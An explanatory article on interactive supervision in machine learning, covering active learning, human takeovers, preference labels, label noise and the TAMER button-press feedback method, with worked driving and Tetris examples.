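# Interactive supervision and pre-labelled data: learners that ask for labels and teachers who intervene when they choose

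## How labels are collected in advance and during learning

Supervised learning is a kind of machine learning in which a program, the learner, is trained on examples paired with the right answers, called labels. Whoever supplies the labels is the teacher. For example, a teacher labels a photograph "dog", and the learner adjusts its internal numbers until it also outputs "dog" for that photograph. It repeats this for thousands of other photographs, and its makers hope it will then label new ones correctly. Usually all the labels are collected before training starts, in what is called a pre-labelled dataset (engineers also speak of batch or offline labelling). The people who label these examples work without regard to what the learner will later get wrong.

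The classic example of data labelled in advance is ImageNet, a collection of roughly 15 million photographs in 22,000 categories, which the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and collaborators presented in 2009. According to Zhu's *Interactive Machine Learning* (2023), 48,940 annotators in 167 countries took more than two years to label it. Models trained on ImageNet eventually classified such pictures more accurately than people.

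A teacher can also work with the learner during training, to answer its queries, score its attempts or take control when it goes wrong. The labels then depend on what that learner does. In practice, the choice depends on whether this is a better use of the teacher's time than labelling a few thousand more examples in advance.

### Who picks the case, and who picks the moment

When teacher and learner work at the same time, someone has to choose which case (a situation or example) to label, and someone has to choose when to label it.

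Picture a car that is learning to drive itself down a straight street, with a human driver in the seat. For four seconds it holds the middle of its lane. Then it starts to drift towards the kerb. By second seven the gap is down to thirty centimetres, and if nobody does anything the tyre will touch at second ten. The camera takes ten frames a second, so the whole scene is a hundred frames. The two choices give four combinations:

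| | The teacher picks the moment | The learner picks the moment |
|---|---|---|
| **The teacher picks the case** | The driver grabs the wheel at second seven. | The car signals that it is ready for a lesson, and the driver decides which bend to demonstrate. |
| **The learner picks the case** | At a red light the driver asks whether the car has any questions, and the car replays the drift. | At second five the car chimes and asks which way to steer. |

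The bottom row is active learning, in which the learner chooses which examples the teacher labels. An agent-initiated request is a label, correction or answer that the teacher gives because the learner asked for it. A teacher-initiated intervention is feedback or control that the teacher gives unasked. A takeover is an intervention in which the teacher controls the system for a while and then hands control back.

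A pre-labelled dataset belongs in the top left square of the table, with all the labelling done before training. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) calls feedback proactive when a person offers it and reactive when a person responds to a request, and it classes ordinary crowd labelling as reactive. That is right for the crowd worker, who chooses neither the picture nor when to label it. The table differs because it counts the people who run the project, who choose both, on the teacher's side. The table also doesn't show a difference between a takeover and a dataset. In a takeover, the driver chooses which second to correct, but only from those that the car's own driving has produced.

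A learner that chooses which cases to ask about needs some measure of where it is likely to be wrong. One common measure is ensemble disagreement, the spread of predictions among several models that learned the same task. Suppose engineers train five networks on the same driving data from different random starting weights. Two seconds into a drive, all five give nearly the same steering angle. At five seconds, two would go straight and three would turn sharply left, so the learner has a reason to ask for a label. However, if the training data has a gap, all five networks can agree and still be wrong.

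Cakmak, Chao and Thomaz (2010), in *Designing Interactions for Robot Active Learners*, tested three of the four squares with people. Twenty-four volunteers taught simple concepts to Simon, an upper-body humanoid robot, by laying out coloured paper shapes. A "house", for example, was any pink triangle above any square. Simon's ensemble was the set of all rules that best fitted the examples. The rules voted on each possible arrangement of shapes, and the robot asked about one that split the vote evenly, so either answer would eliminate half the rules.

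When the robot Simon asked no questions, only six of the 24 teachers taught it exactly the right concept. It did significantly better in all three modes with questions: one in which it asked after every label, one in which it asked only when the teacher's examples had stopped being informative, and one in which it waited for the teacher to say "do you have any questions?" Its performance did not differ significantly among those three. Control over the timing of questions mattered more to the teachers' comfort than to Simon's performance. When they had to choose between the last two modes, two thirds of the teachers chose the one in which Simon waited to be invited.

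The sessions with questions were no shorter, though. Teachers overestimated how much the robot had learned when it asked no questions, and underestimated it so badly when it did ask that they kept teaching after it had nothing left to learn. The comparison is also flawed because everyone started with the mode without questions and each mode used a different concept, so practice or an easier concept may explain part of the gap.

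Most real systems combine several ways of collecting labels. *RoboCopilot* (2025), a system for teaching robot arms, starts with recorded human demonstrations, then lets the robot act and has a person take over when it fails. In *Mixed-Initiative Active Learning*, Cakmak and Thomaz propose that the teacher and learner both choose examples. Other researchers start with demonstrations, then refine the result by asking which of two behaviours is better.

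### Why it matters whose driving the labels describe

A policy is the rule a learner uses to choose an action in each situation. The car's policy takes the camera image and the speed and outputs a steering angle. Its actions also influence the situations it faces next, because how the car steers now affects what its camera sees a moment later.

On-policy data is data collected from the current policy's own behaviour. The hundred frames of the drift are on-policy for this car today, but they will not be after another week of training, because the policy will have changed. Ten hours of film from a careful human driver are not on-policy, and they may contain no frame with a tyre thirty centimetres from the kerb, because careful drivers do not drive that close to it.

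Such a difference between the situations in the training data and those the learner meets in use is called distribution shift. In driving, the learner's own errors increase the shift. A small steering error brings the car to a place the training data covers thinly, where the learner steers worse, and this takes the car somewhere the data does not cover at all. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2021), in *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, call this compounding of errors one of the major drawbacks of copying recorded demonstrations. An image classifier can also suffer from distribution shift if its users take darker photographs than the ones in its dataset, but a wrong answer about one photograph does not change the next photograph.

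### What the ten seconds leave behind

The simplest record is a class label. A few days after a drive, an annotator opens the frame from six seconds in and labels it "too close to the kerb". With enough such frames, engineers can train a classifier to recognise the danger, but the labels don't specify how the car should have steered.

A reward carries even less information. When a passenger with two buttons presses "bad" at second seven, the system records only the time and a minus one. This is evaluative feedback, which grades an action without supplying a better one. It is easy to give, even for someone who can't drive. But if the car started drifting at second four and makes ten steering decisions a second, it made thirty between the start of the drift and the press. Working out which earlier action the feedback refers to is called credit assignment, and a single grade for the whole drive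 would make it harder. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that feedback on single steps is much easier to learn from but often too tedious for people to provide.

With a corrected action, the teacher supplies the steering angle that the car should have used, such as three degrees left at second five. *Interactive Imitation Learning for Dexterous Robotic Manipulation* (2025) separates this feedback, on how to improve, from feedback on how well the learner did, and notes that corrections carry more direct information about the policy but depend more on human supervision. *RoboCopilot* notes that people find it hard to label recorded movements afterwards, especially those of a robot arm. Labelling live is also difficult if the teacher's steering wheel is not connected to anything. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) explain in *Expert Intervention Learning*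 that teachers who do not feel the consequences of their corrections respond late and then overcorrect.

In a takeover, the driver's steering controls the car. Suppose the driver takes the wheel at second seven, has the car back in the middle of the lane by second nine, and then lets go. The takeover produces twenty frames, each labelled with a human steering angle, from a part of the road that the careful driver's ten hours of film may not include.

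A preference label is a judgement that one of two outputs or behaviours is better. Here a person watches the drift next to another ten-second clip, in which the car stays in its lane, and picks the second. To learn from such choices, engineers usually train a reward model, a model that learns from human judgements to score behaviour. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r1 and r2 are the total scores of two clips, the probability that a person prefers clip 1 is

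P(1 preferred to 2) = exp(r1) / (exp(r1) + exp(r2)).

Suppose clip 1, the steady drive, has a score of 2 and clip 2, the drift, has a score of 0. Then exp(2) is about 7.39 and exp(0) is 1, so the predicted probability that clip 1 is preferred is 7.39 / 8.39, or about 0.88. Equal scores would give one half. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so scores of 12 and 10 also give 0.88, and the scores have no natural zero.

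Training adjusts the reward model until its predictions fit the choices people made. The usual penalty for each choice is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. The penalty is about 0.13 if the person picks the steady drive and about 2.13 if they pick the drift, which shifts the model's scores much more. The formula allows for an unreliable teacher, since it gives the drift a probability of about one in eight. But it assumes that errors are random and less likely when the gap in scores is larger, so it does not account for a labeller who consistently mistakes the kerb for a lane marking. Credit assignment also remains a problem, because a clip's score is the sum of the scores of its moments, and one choice does not show which moment made the difference.

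The car might instead ask a question. Cakmak and Thomaz, in *Designing Robot Learners that Ask Good Questions*, distinguish requests for a label, for a demonstration and for information about a feature. For the car, these could be "was that too close?", "show me how to take this bend" and "does the distance to the kerb matter when the road is empty?" The answer to the last question may apply to thousands of frames at once, if the learner can turn a sentence into a change of policy.

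From the start of the scene to second seven, the driver did nothing. Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025) argue in *MILE* that most methods waste such stretches, since the absence of an intervention is also evidence about the state of the car and its choice of action. Metz and colleagues note that a system can treat inaction as silent agreement. Spencer and colleagues build this into training by counting the car's actions as good enough for as long as the expert leaves it alone. But the driver also did nothing between seconds four and seven, when the car was already drifting. To account for such delays, Spencer and colleagues' method marks the last stretch before a takeover as bad, and somebody has to decide how long that stretch is.

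Teachers may also be silent for reasons unrelated to the driving. They tend to give less feedback as learning goes on, out of boredom or fatigue, according to *Reinforcement Learning Approaches in Social Robotics* (2020). A driver who says nothing in the second hour may be content or half asleep. The meaning of silence also depends on the teacher's instructions. Zhang and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers told trainers that the learner would take their silence either as approval or as disapproval. To do well, the learner had to interpret silence the same way.

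### What each way of collecting labels has going for it

People can audit a fixed dataset before any learner trains on it, for example by counting the night scenes and removing mislabelled frames. This check is easy to skip when a system learns from live feedback. In *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Schwager, Anastasio and colleagues, 2026), 43 people drove a simulator in which an assistance system adjusted its speed to their use of the pedals and the speed lever. The system learned every intervention directly, including accidental ones, and the drivers whose slips it had learned found it irritating to overwrite them.

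Several annotators can also look at the same item, such as the frame from second six, and vote on its label. On a real street, only one driver can take over during a given ten seconds, because the takeover changes what happens next. Annotators can also work in parallel, as tens of thousands did for ImageNet, while a person taking over can handle only one car at a time.

Reuse may be the largest advantage of collecting labels in advance. Zhang and colleagues tabulate 30 papers on learning from human guidance. Twelve of them needed a human trainer to be available while the agent learned, and none of those published its feedback, while eight of the other eighteen did. Interactive feedback could in principle be published too, but a press of the "bad" button applies to what one policy did at one moment, so it is less useful to someone training a different agent.

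Researchers make two main claims for interactive supervision. The first is that it needs fewer labels. Zhu reports that a learner that chooses its own examples can need exponentially fewer of them on simple problems with clean labels, but adds that such gains typically depend on a simple class of models and favourable noise. The second claim is that the labels cover situations where the learner makes mistakes. Celemin, Pérez-Dattari and colleagues (2022), in *Interactive Imitation Learning in Robotics*, hold that feedback on the learner's own movements minimises distribution shift. *Human-Interactive Robot Learning* adds that exploration should also be safer, because people can step in before a catastrophe.

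Both of those works set out to win support for the approach, and much of the evidence in the field comes from simulated teachers. Cakmak and colleagues observed in 2010 that most of the reported gains from active learning relied on an automatic source of labels, and the 2023 survey of human feedback still found many studies that simulate it. A simulated teacher presses the button on time and never gets bored. Simulation also leaves out the attention that teaching requires, such as the seven seconds the driver in the example spent watching the road to produce two seconds of steering. Seven cases, from classifiers that pick their own examples to coding agents that stop to ask, test whether the two claims hold with real teachers and whether the same effort would have achieved more if used to build a fixed dataset.

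## A classifier that chooses which examples to have labelled

The easiest case of active learning to work through by hand is one where the learner has a single number to learn. Suppose engineers want a classifier that takes the gap between a car's tyre and the kerb and outputs "too close" or "fine". The teacher has a cut-off in mind and labels a frame "too close" if its gap is smaller than the cut-off, and "fine" otherwise. The learner has to find that cut-off. The engineers want 95% confidence of getting a rule that mislabels at most 1% of future frames.

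With a pre-labelled dataset, the teacher labels every frame in a random sample. The learner sets its cut-off at the widest gap that the teacher called too close, so it errs only on frames between that gap and the true cut-off. Its error exceeds 1% only if none of the labelled frames came from the 1% of frames just below the true cut-off. A random frame falls outside that 1% with probability 0.99, and n random frames all do so with probability 0.99 to the power n. This probability drops below 0.05 at n = 299, so about 300 labels are enough to keep the error within 1% with 95% probability.

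An active learner can start from the same 300 frames without their labels. It sorts them by gap and has the teacher label the middle one. If the teacher says "fine", every frame with a wider gap must be fine too, and the learner moves on to the middle of the narrower half. The switch from "too close" to "fine" can fall in 301 places, and nine yes-or-no answers can distinguish 512 possibilities, so nine labels always suffice. The learner can then infer the other 291 labels and produce the same classifier that all 300 labels would have given. For an error of 0.1%, random labelling needs about 3,000 labels and binary search needs about 12. In general, if the engineers will accept an error of ε, the two methods need on the order of 1/ε and log(1/ε) labels respectively.

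Somebody still has to collect the 300 frames. The learner also has to ask its questions one at a time, because each depends on the previous answer, whereas thirty annotators could label the 300 frames in parallel. As a compromise, the learner can ask in batches. A batch of 17 evenly spaced frames narrows the 301 places to at most 17, and a second batch of 16 identifies the right one, so two rounds take 33 labels. With larger models, the teacher also waits while the learner retrains. In *Survey of Active Learning Hyperparameters*, Gonsior, Rieß and colleagues (2025) cut off any method that needed more than five minutes of computing per round, reasoning that annotators will wait about as long as a coffee break.

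### How the learner finds its next question

Most classifiers take in far more than one number, so there is no line along which to sort the examples. Uncertainty sampling asks instead about the example whose label the current model is least sure of. The learner trains on a few random labels, computes a probability for each possible label of each unlabelled example, and picks the example x with the highest entropy,

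H(x) = −Σ P(y|x) log P(y|x),

where the sum runs over the possible labels y. With two labels and natural logarithms, a frame to which the model gives even odds has an entropy of 0.69, a 90-to-10 frame has 0.33 and a 99-to-1 frame has 0.06. The teacher labels the top example, or the top hundred, and the learner retrains and scores the rest again. Lowell, Lipton and Wallace (2018), in *Practical Obstacles to Deploying Active Learning*, call this perhaps the most widely used rule in the field. On the kerb problem it amounts to binary search, as long as the model puts its cut-off in the middle of the stretch it has not yet resolved.

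Query by committee uses disagreement instead, as the robot Simon did with its voting rules. In the original version, the learner randomly draws an unlabelled example and two classifiers that fit every label so far, and asks for the example's label only if the two disagree. Dasgupta and Tosh (2018) prove in *Structural query-by-committee* that if two classifiers drawn this way disagree about an example with probability u, any answer rules out at least a share u/2 of the remaining classifiers.

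The CAL algorithm, which David Cohn, Les Atlas and Richard Ladner published in 1994, is more cautious. It keeps every rule that agrees with all the labels so far, and it requests a label for a new example only if two of the remaining rules disagree on it. If they all agree, it needs no label, because the correct rule is among them and so their shared answer is right. In the kerb problem, the remaining rules are the cut-offs between the widest gap known to be too close and the narrowest gap known to be fine. If the 300 frames arrive in random order and the true cut-off lies near the middle, CAL requests labels for 11 of them on average.

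How many labels CAL saves on harder problems depends on the disagreement coefficient. This is calculated from the share of examples on which at least two rules with an error of at most r disagree. The coefficient is the largest ratio of that share to r, for any r above the target error ε. On the kerb problem, rules with an error of at most 1% have cut-offs within 1% of the frames on either side of the true one, so they disagree on 2% of frames and the coefficient is 2. With more inputs, the coefficient can be as large as 1/ε. The surviving rules then disagree on almost every example, and CAL may ask for nearly all the labels.

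### Choosing from a pool and inventing a question

All of these methods ask about examples from an existing set, which researchers call a pool. A learner could also invent its own questions, which theorists call membership queries. If every gap up to some maximum is equally common, a learner that can ask about any gap halves the range with each question and finds the cut-off to within 1% after seven questions, without any recorded frames.

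It's much harder to invent a photograph. Eric Baum and Kevin Lang tried something similar in 1992, in *Query Learning Can Work Poorly when a Human Oracle Is Used*. Their neural network was learning to recognise handwritten characters, and it composed new images for a person to label. The most informative images for the network lay between two characters, so many were blends that the person could not recognise as anything and that had no correct label.

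Sharma (2026), in *When Can Unlabeled Data Pools Replace Membership Queries?*, describes the obstacle more generally. An expert can often label a faulty input as faulty, but may be unable to judge other inputs a learner could construct because they are malformed, ambiguous or outside the expert's competence. A pool of real examples avoids this if the expert can judge everything in it. Sharma mainly studies how many more labels a learner needs when it can choose only from a pool.

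The paper answers it for rules that divide the inputs with one flat boundary, such as a line in two dimensions or a plane in three, when some such rule labels everything correctly. A learner that invents its questions needs on the order of n log(1/ε) labels, up to smaller factors, to learn a boundary in n dimensions, however the data are distributed. If the boundary passes through the origin, only an example's direction matters, and Sharma proves that a pool learner needs nearly as few labels if the data put no probability on any flat surface through the origin and examples turn up near every direction or its opposite. An example in the opposite direction is just as useful because its label is reversed. The learner works out which question it would invent, waits for a real example close enough to it, and asks for that example's label. The real example may lie just across the boundary and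 get the other label, so much of the proof is about a search that tolerates wrong answers for examples near the boundary.

If either condition fails, there are distributions on which a pool learner needs on the order of 1/ε labels, even with unlimited unlabelled data. Sharma's example for the condition on directions places clusters of data along a parabola. Each candidate rule is a straight line that separates one cluster from all the others, except for one candidate that leaves every cluster on the same side. A label for a real example therefore tests only one candidate line. But the lines get steeper along the curve, so a learner that can invent a point far out to the side can place it above some lines and below the rest. One label can then eliminate half the candidates. With 1,024 clusters and a target error of about one in 4,000, the pool learner needs at least 512 labels in the worst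 case, and the inventing learner needs at most 11.

Even where both conditions hold, the pool learner may need a great many unlabelled examples. In three or more dimensions, for any pool size fixed in advance, Sharma constructs a distribution that meets both conditions and still forces the learner to request on the order of 1/ε labels, because informative examples are so rare that the pool will almost certainly contain none. The pool may also have to be enormous for ordinary data. For bell-curve data and boundaries that need not pass through the centre, Sharma cites a 2024 result by Diakonikolas, Kane and Ma which implies that a learner with so few labels must sometimes search a pool that grows exponentially with 1/ε. A driving company with millions of hours of unlabelled film may still find it worthwhile to use more film in order to label less, but at a 1% error no fleet could record a pool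 exponential in 1/ε.

### Demonstrations, annotation and interaction on one problem

The appendix to Sharma's paper compares three ways of training on the same problem. A program generates steps of reasoning, an expert can say whether a step is valid, and the learner is a verifier that has to reproduce the expert's verdicts. The steps are points on a circle, and there are M candidate verifiers, each accepting one half of the circle. Each half is rotated slightly from the next, so neighbouring verifiers disagree on only one point in 2M.

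A learner that copies successful demonstrations sees only steps that the expert accepts. Such a step rules out a neighbouring verifier only if it falls in the thin sliver that the neighbour would have rejected. In offline annotation, the learner has a pool of generated steps and chooses which of them the expert judges, so it can run a binary search, but the pool has to contain a step near each place where the search may need to cut. In interactive verification the program generates its next step in response to earlier verdicts, and can produce the step the search needs. Sharma's formulas give these figures for 1,024 candidates and 95% confidence:

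| Way of training | What the expert supplies | Steps generated or shown |
|---|---|---|
| Successful demonstrations | 2,400 to 7,600 demonstrations | the same 2,400 to 7,600 |
| Offline annotation | 10 verdicts | a pool of 2,400 to 81,000 |
| Interactive verification | 10 verdicts | 10 |

In the worst case, a learner needs at least the lower figure in each range, and the upper figure is always enough. The entire saving in expert labour comes from letting the learner choose what the expert judges. Letting it also influence what the program generates reduces the number of generated steps but not the number of verdicts. That reduction matters a great deal if each step is a minute of driving, but little if steps are easy to generate. Sharma built the problem to separate the three, and the goal is to match the expert's verdicts on every step. If the learner only had to produce some valid step,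 it could copy a single demonstration.

### When the teacher is sometimes wrong

All of these savings depend on the labels being correct. Lopes and Montesano (2014) observed in *Active Learning for Autonomous Intelligent Agents* that the theory traditionally treats the source of labels as unbiased and consistent, but labels from people are often both biased and inconsistent.

Suppose the teacher in the kerb problem gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, at random. The chance that nine answers are all right is 0.9 to the power nine, or about 39%. A single wrong answer sends the binary search into the wrong half of the frames, and the search never rechecks earlier answers. Three hundred random labels would contain about 30 errors, so a learner that uses them also needs more labels than it would without errors. But it can choose the cut-off that contradicts the fewest labels, so the many correct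 labels near each wrong one outweigh it.

When the teacher sometimes answers wrongly, the learner can repeat each question and take the majority answer. At an error rate of 10%, asking each of the nine questions three times makes all nine majorities right 77% of the time. Asking five times raises this to 93%, and asking seven times raises it to 98%, for a total of 63 labels. As the error rate β approaches one half, the number of repeats grows in proportion to 1/(1 − 2β)², which is about 1.6 at an error rate of 10%, 25 at 40% and 2,500 at 49%. Sharma proves that the results for flat boundaries still hold under this kind of noise if the number of labels increases by the same factor and a further logarithmic factor.

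Repeating every question is wasteful, because most answers were right the first time. Dasgupta and Tosh instead give each candidate rule a weight and reduce that weight, without eliminating the rule, when an answer contradicts it. For a teacher who is wrong 10% of the time, the natural choice is to divide the weight by nine, since a right answer is nine times as likely as a wrong one. If the first answer is wrong, the true cut-off has a ninth of the weight of the rules that fit that answer, and a few later answers can restore it. Dasgupta and Tosh prove that this procedure still converges on the right rule. When 10% of answers are wrong, each one carries only about 0.53 bits of information, so picking out one of 301 equally likely positions with 95% confidence takes at least 15 answers, whatever questions the learner asks.

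Both remedies rely on errors being independent. Suppose the true cut-off comes after the 60th of the 300 sorted frames, and a shadow in the 150th frame looks like a kerb. The teacher calls that frame too close, and would do so all seven times if asked seven times. Binary search starts at that frame, discards everything narrower, and gets the answer "fine" to every later question. It therefore puts the cut-off at frame 150, which mislabels 90 frames (30%). With all 300 labels, including the same wrong one, a learner would put the cut-off after frame 60 and contradict only the wrong label.

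Sharma's version of the majority vote requests labels for several different examples that lie close together. This would help if the teacher had misread only one frame, but not if the teacher misreads every frame with that kind of shadow. The searches in the paper can ask repeatedly about directions so rare that a few badly placed errors would make the searches fail. Sharma leaves open whether a learner that chooses from a pool can match one that invents its own questions when errors may fall anywhere.

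Lower bounds show how many labels such noise can force any active learner to request. Matti Kääriäinen proved in 2006 that, in the worst case, getting within ε of the best available rule's error rate, ν, takes on the order of ν²/ε² labels, even when the learner chooses every question. Suppose, for example, that on a fifth of all frames the teacher gives one answer 52.5% of the time and the other 47.5%. Predicting the less common answer on those frames lowers accuracy by one percentage point, and finding out which answer is more common takes about a thousand labels for 95% confidence. Careful selection can direct all of those labels to the right frames, but it can't reduce the number needed there.

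Random labelling needs on the order of ν/ε² labels in the same situation, so an active learner can still manage with fewer labels by a factor of about 1/ν, which is ten when the best rule errs 10% of the time. Sharma cites a 2025 result by Steve Hanneke that achieves this reduction in its main term. However, halving ε now quadruples the number of labels both kinds of learner need, so the active learner loses the exponential advantage it had in the kerb problem. Zhu recovers that advantage by changing the goal so that the classifier may decline to predict, for a fixed penalty, where the labels are nearly random. It then has no reason to keep asking for labels there. This suits a system that can hand hard cases to a person.

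### Data that one model chose

Actively chosen examples are not a representative sample. If the cut-off falls after frame 60 and the teacher makes no mistakes, binary search requests eight labels, of which three are "too close". An estimate from those labels would be that 38% of frames are too close, when the true figure is 20%. *Active Learning for Biodiversity Monitoring* (2026) warns that this shift can also distort accuracy estimates and the choice of decision thresholds, and recommends keeping a separate, representative test set. The labels for that test set should count towards the labelling budget, but comparisons of active and random selection often leave them out.

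The bias is more harmful when the model is confidently wrong. Suppose snow hides the kerb in 5% of frames, and the teacher labels all of those frames "too close", whatever gap the sensor reports. A random set of 300 frames would include about 15 of them, and the engineers would notice the conflict. A learner that selects only frames with gaps near its cut-off may never select one where snow hides the kerb.

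Lowell and colleagues tested what happens when the model that chose the data is replaced by another. They used three kinds of text classifier: a support vector machine, an older method, and two neural networks, one convolutional and one recurrent. The tasks were to classify film reviews, product reviews and factual questions, and to tell objective sentences from subjective ones. Each model began with a random 2.5% of the pool and then chose further examples by uncertainty, by committee or by a related measure of disagreement, until it had 10% or 20% of the pool. They then trained every model on every other model's choices and compared the results with those from random samples of the same size, averaging over ten runs.

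Models trained on examples they had chosen themselves beat random selection in 60.9% of cases, often by less than a percentage point, but models trained on another model's choices beat it in only 37.5%. The worst case was on product reviews, where the convolutional network reached 74.1% accuracy with a random fifth of the pool, 74.9% with a fifth chosen by its own committee, and 65.2% with a fifth chosen by the recurrent network's committee. Someone who labelled the recurrent network's choices and then switched to the convolutional network would have done far better to label at random.

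The results were better for finding names of people, places and organisations in text. On this task, actively chosen data gave consistent gains over random data, and the gains largely carried over to the other model. On one large collection, a model scored 73.8 with random data, 75.5 with data it chose itself and 75.4 with data the other model chose. These are F1 scores, which combine how many of the names the model finds with how many of its finds are right. Reusing another model's choices therefore does not always hurt, but Lowell and colleagues found no way to predict when it will. In three quarters of the text-classification settings, at least one selection method beat random selection, but which methods did so varied. A team with one labelling budget has to pick a method in advance, and can check the choice afterwards only by also paying for a random sample.

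### Whether selection still beats random labelling

Later work has not settled the matter. Gonsior and colleagues ran the largest comparison so far to find out why earlier studies contradict each other. One of those studies had found that random sampling beat most active methods in 89% of its experiments, while others had found clear gains from active methods. The comparison covered 28 implementations of selection methods on 92 datasets, with more than 4.6 million combinations of settings, and took about 3.6 million hours of processor time. When they drew small random subsets of these combinations, the rankings of the methods varied widely, and they became stable only with several thousand combinations. Most of the earlier studies they tabulate covered more than that, but usually varied only a few settings and fixed the others arbitrarily.

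The results also depended on the software. Two implementations of the same selection method, QUIRE, gave results with a correlation of only 44.5%, and even two implementations of random sampling reached only 78.5%. The datasets were mostly tables of numbers, with at most 20,000 examples each, so the study is better evidence about the reliability of such comparisons than about large image or language models.

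*Gradient-Discrepancy Acquisition for Pool-Based Active Learning* (2026) provides more direct evidence on text and images. On 20 Newsgroups, a standard collection of online posts to sort by topic, the paper's own selection method was usually among the best, and its lead over random selection grew with the number of labels. Plain uncertainty sampling and random selection were generally less competitive there. On STL-10, a set of small photographs, random selection with a simple network stayed close to BADGE, one of the stronger established methods, at larger labelling budgets. The performance of a method that picks examples to cover the pool evenly dropped noticeably halfway through, then recovered. These results are averages over five runs, and the paper introduced one of the methods being compared.

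*Active Learning for Biodiversity Monitoring* notes that reported results for random sampling differ by as much as 13% between studies with the same dataset and settings, so an active method's two-point lead over a single random run may be due to chance. The paper also says that selection tends to match random labelling or fall behind it when there are very few initial labels, large batches or distribution shift, all of which are common in practice. *Reassessing Active Learning Adoption in Contemporary NLP* (2025), a survey of language-processing researchers, found that the effort of building an annotation interface and doubts about effectiveness still keep them from using active learning, as they did in a similar survey in 2009.

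Gonsior and colleagues note that most of the gain from selection comes in the early rounds, and that the methods perform about equally well once there are enough labels. Letting a classifier choose therefore makes most sense when labels are expensive and the budget is small, the team intends to keep the model, and enough randomly chosen examples are labelled at the start to make the classifier's uncertainty estimates informative.

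## Reward given by button press: TAMER and COACH

A moving car can't wait for a teacher's answer the way a classifier that chooses its own examples can, and it may never ask about a mistake it doesn't detect. A simple alternative is evaluative feedback from a teacher who watches the learner act and presses "good" or "bad" at any moment. This can work even for a robot with too many joints to steer by hand. *TAMER* (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement; Knox and Stone, 2008) introduced the method that much of the later work builds on.

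In TAMER, the learner trains a model, written Ĥ(s, a), that predicts how the trainer would score action a in situation s. At each step, the learner takes the available action with the highest predicted score. If the trainer then presses a button, the learner moves its prediction for that action towards the value of the press. If the trainer does nothing, the model doesn't change. Each press is therefore a label in ordinary supervised learning. Ĥ serves as a reward model, but it learns from scores for single actions instead of comparisons between outputs.

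Knox and Stone first tested TAMER on Tetris, in which falling pieces pile up on a grid and every completed row disappears. The learner chose where each piece would land. It described the board with 22 numbers, including the heights of the ten columns and the number of holes (empty cells with a block above them), and it described a placement by how much each number would change. The predicted score is a weighted sum of those changes, Σ wᵢ Δfᵢ. After a press worth h, each weight changes as follows:

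wᵢ ← wᵢ + α (h − predicted score) Δfᵢ

Here α, the step size, sets how much one press changes the weights. Suppose all the weights start at zero, α is 0.1, and the learner places a piece that opens two holes and raises the tallest column by one. The trainer presses "bad", which counts as −1. The weight on holes falls to −0.2 and the weight on the tallest column to −0.1. The model now predicts a lower score for any placement that makes a hole, including on boards the trainer has never seen.

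TAMER picks the action with the best immediate score, without adding up the scores that might follow. Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error, normally does add up future rewards, because a good move may be rewarded only much later. Knox and Stone argue that a human trainer has already thought about the consequences when pressing the button. Adding up future presses can even do harm. Suppose a robot is three steps from a door and its trainer praises every step towards it. Walking straight there earns three presses. If the robot first steps back and the trainer doesn't penalise it, it earns four, and by stepping back and forth it can collect praise forever without reaching the door. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) report in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* that systems that treated human feedback as a reward to accumulate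 often fell into such loops.

A learner that always takes the action with the highest prediction would normally get stuck on the first one that works. A trainer makes this less of a problem, because each "bad" lowers that action's prediction until another action's is higher. But Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, note that the learner needs some other way to explore if there are good actions the trainer doesn't know about.

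### Tetris in three games

Nine people trained Tetris agents. Five knew artificial intelligence well and four had no background in computer science. They learned how to use the keys and that the goal was to clear as many lines as possible, but nothing about the model or its 22 numbers. Each had two practice runs, and Knox and Stone reported the third. They compared the results with published figures for programs that learned from the game's own score:

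| Learner | Mean lines cleared in game 3 | Best mean | Games needed for the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAMER | 65.89 | 65.89 | 3 |
| Relational reinforcement learning | 5 | 50 | 120 |
| Policy iteration | about 0 | 3,183 | 1,500 |
| Cross-entropy search | about 0 | 348,895 | 5,000 |
| Genetic algorithm | about 0 | 586,103 | 3,000 |

The trainers produced a usable player within three games, but the genetic algorithm eventually cleared almost 9,000 times as many lines. The comparison at game three also slightly favours the trainers. Another version of the relational learner had reached about 42 lines by then, but its designers rejected it because it soon forgot what it had learned. The three games also exclude the trainers' own practice.

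Knox and Stone suspected that the low peak came from the fixed step size or from a linear model too simple to represent the trainer's judgement. Feedback increased until the third game and then dropped sharply, although the games lasted about as long. By the end of the fifth game most trainers had stopped giving feedback, and said they didn't think they could improve the agent any further.

### Which action a late press refers to

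A Tetris piece takes more than a second to place, so it is clear which placement a button press refers to. This is less clear in Knox and Stone's second task, Mountain Car, where a simulated car between two steep hills has to rock back and forth until it has the speed to reach the top of one. The car acts about every 150 milliseconds, so it has taken several more actions by the time a press arrives. The learner then has to work out which actions the press was for, which is a credit assignment problem. The same lag can cause a teacher to grab the wheel too late.

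Knox and Stone's solution is to treat the trainer's delay as random, with a probability density f. If a step began b seconds before the press and ended a seconds before it, its credit is the probability that the delay falls between a and b:

credit = ∫ f(x) dx, from x = a to x = b

For example, suppose a trainer presses "bad" at 10.0 seconds, the delay is equally likely to be anything between 0.2 and 0.8 seconds, and a car takes a new steering action every 0.2 seconds.

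| Step | Steering | Delay if the press refers to this step | Credit | Credit if the learner ignores delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.2 to 9.4 s | straight | 0.6 to 0.8 s | 1/3 | 0 |
| 9.4 to 9.6 s | towards the kerb | 0.4 to 0.6 s | 1/3 | 0 |
| 9.6 to 9.8 s | straight | 0.2 to 0.4 s | 1/3 | 0 |
| 9.8 to 10.0 s | away from the kerb | 0 to 0.2 s | 0 | 1 |

If the learner ignores the trainer's delay, it assigns all the blame to the step from 9.8 to 10.0 seconds. That is the only one of the four steps that the trainer cannot have had time to react to, and the car was correcting its mistake at the time.

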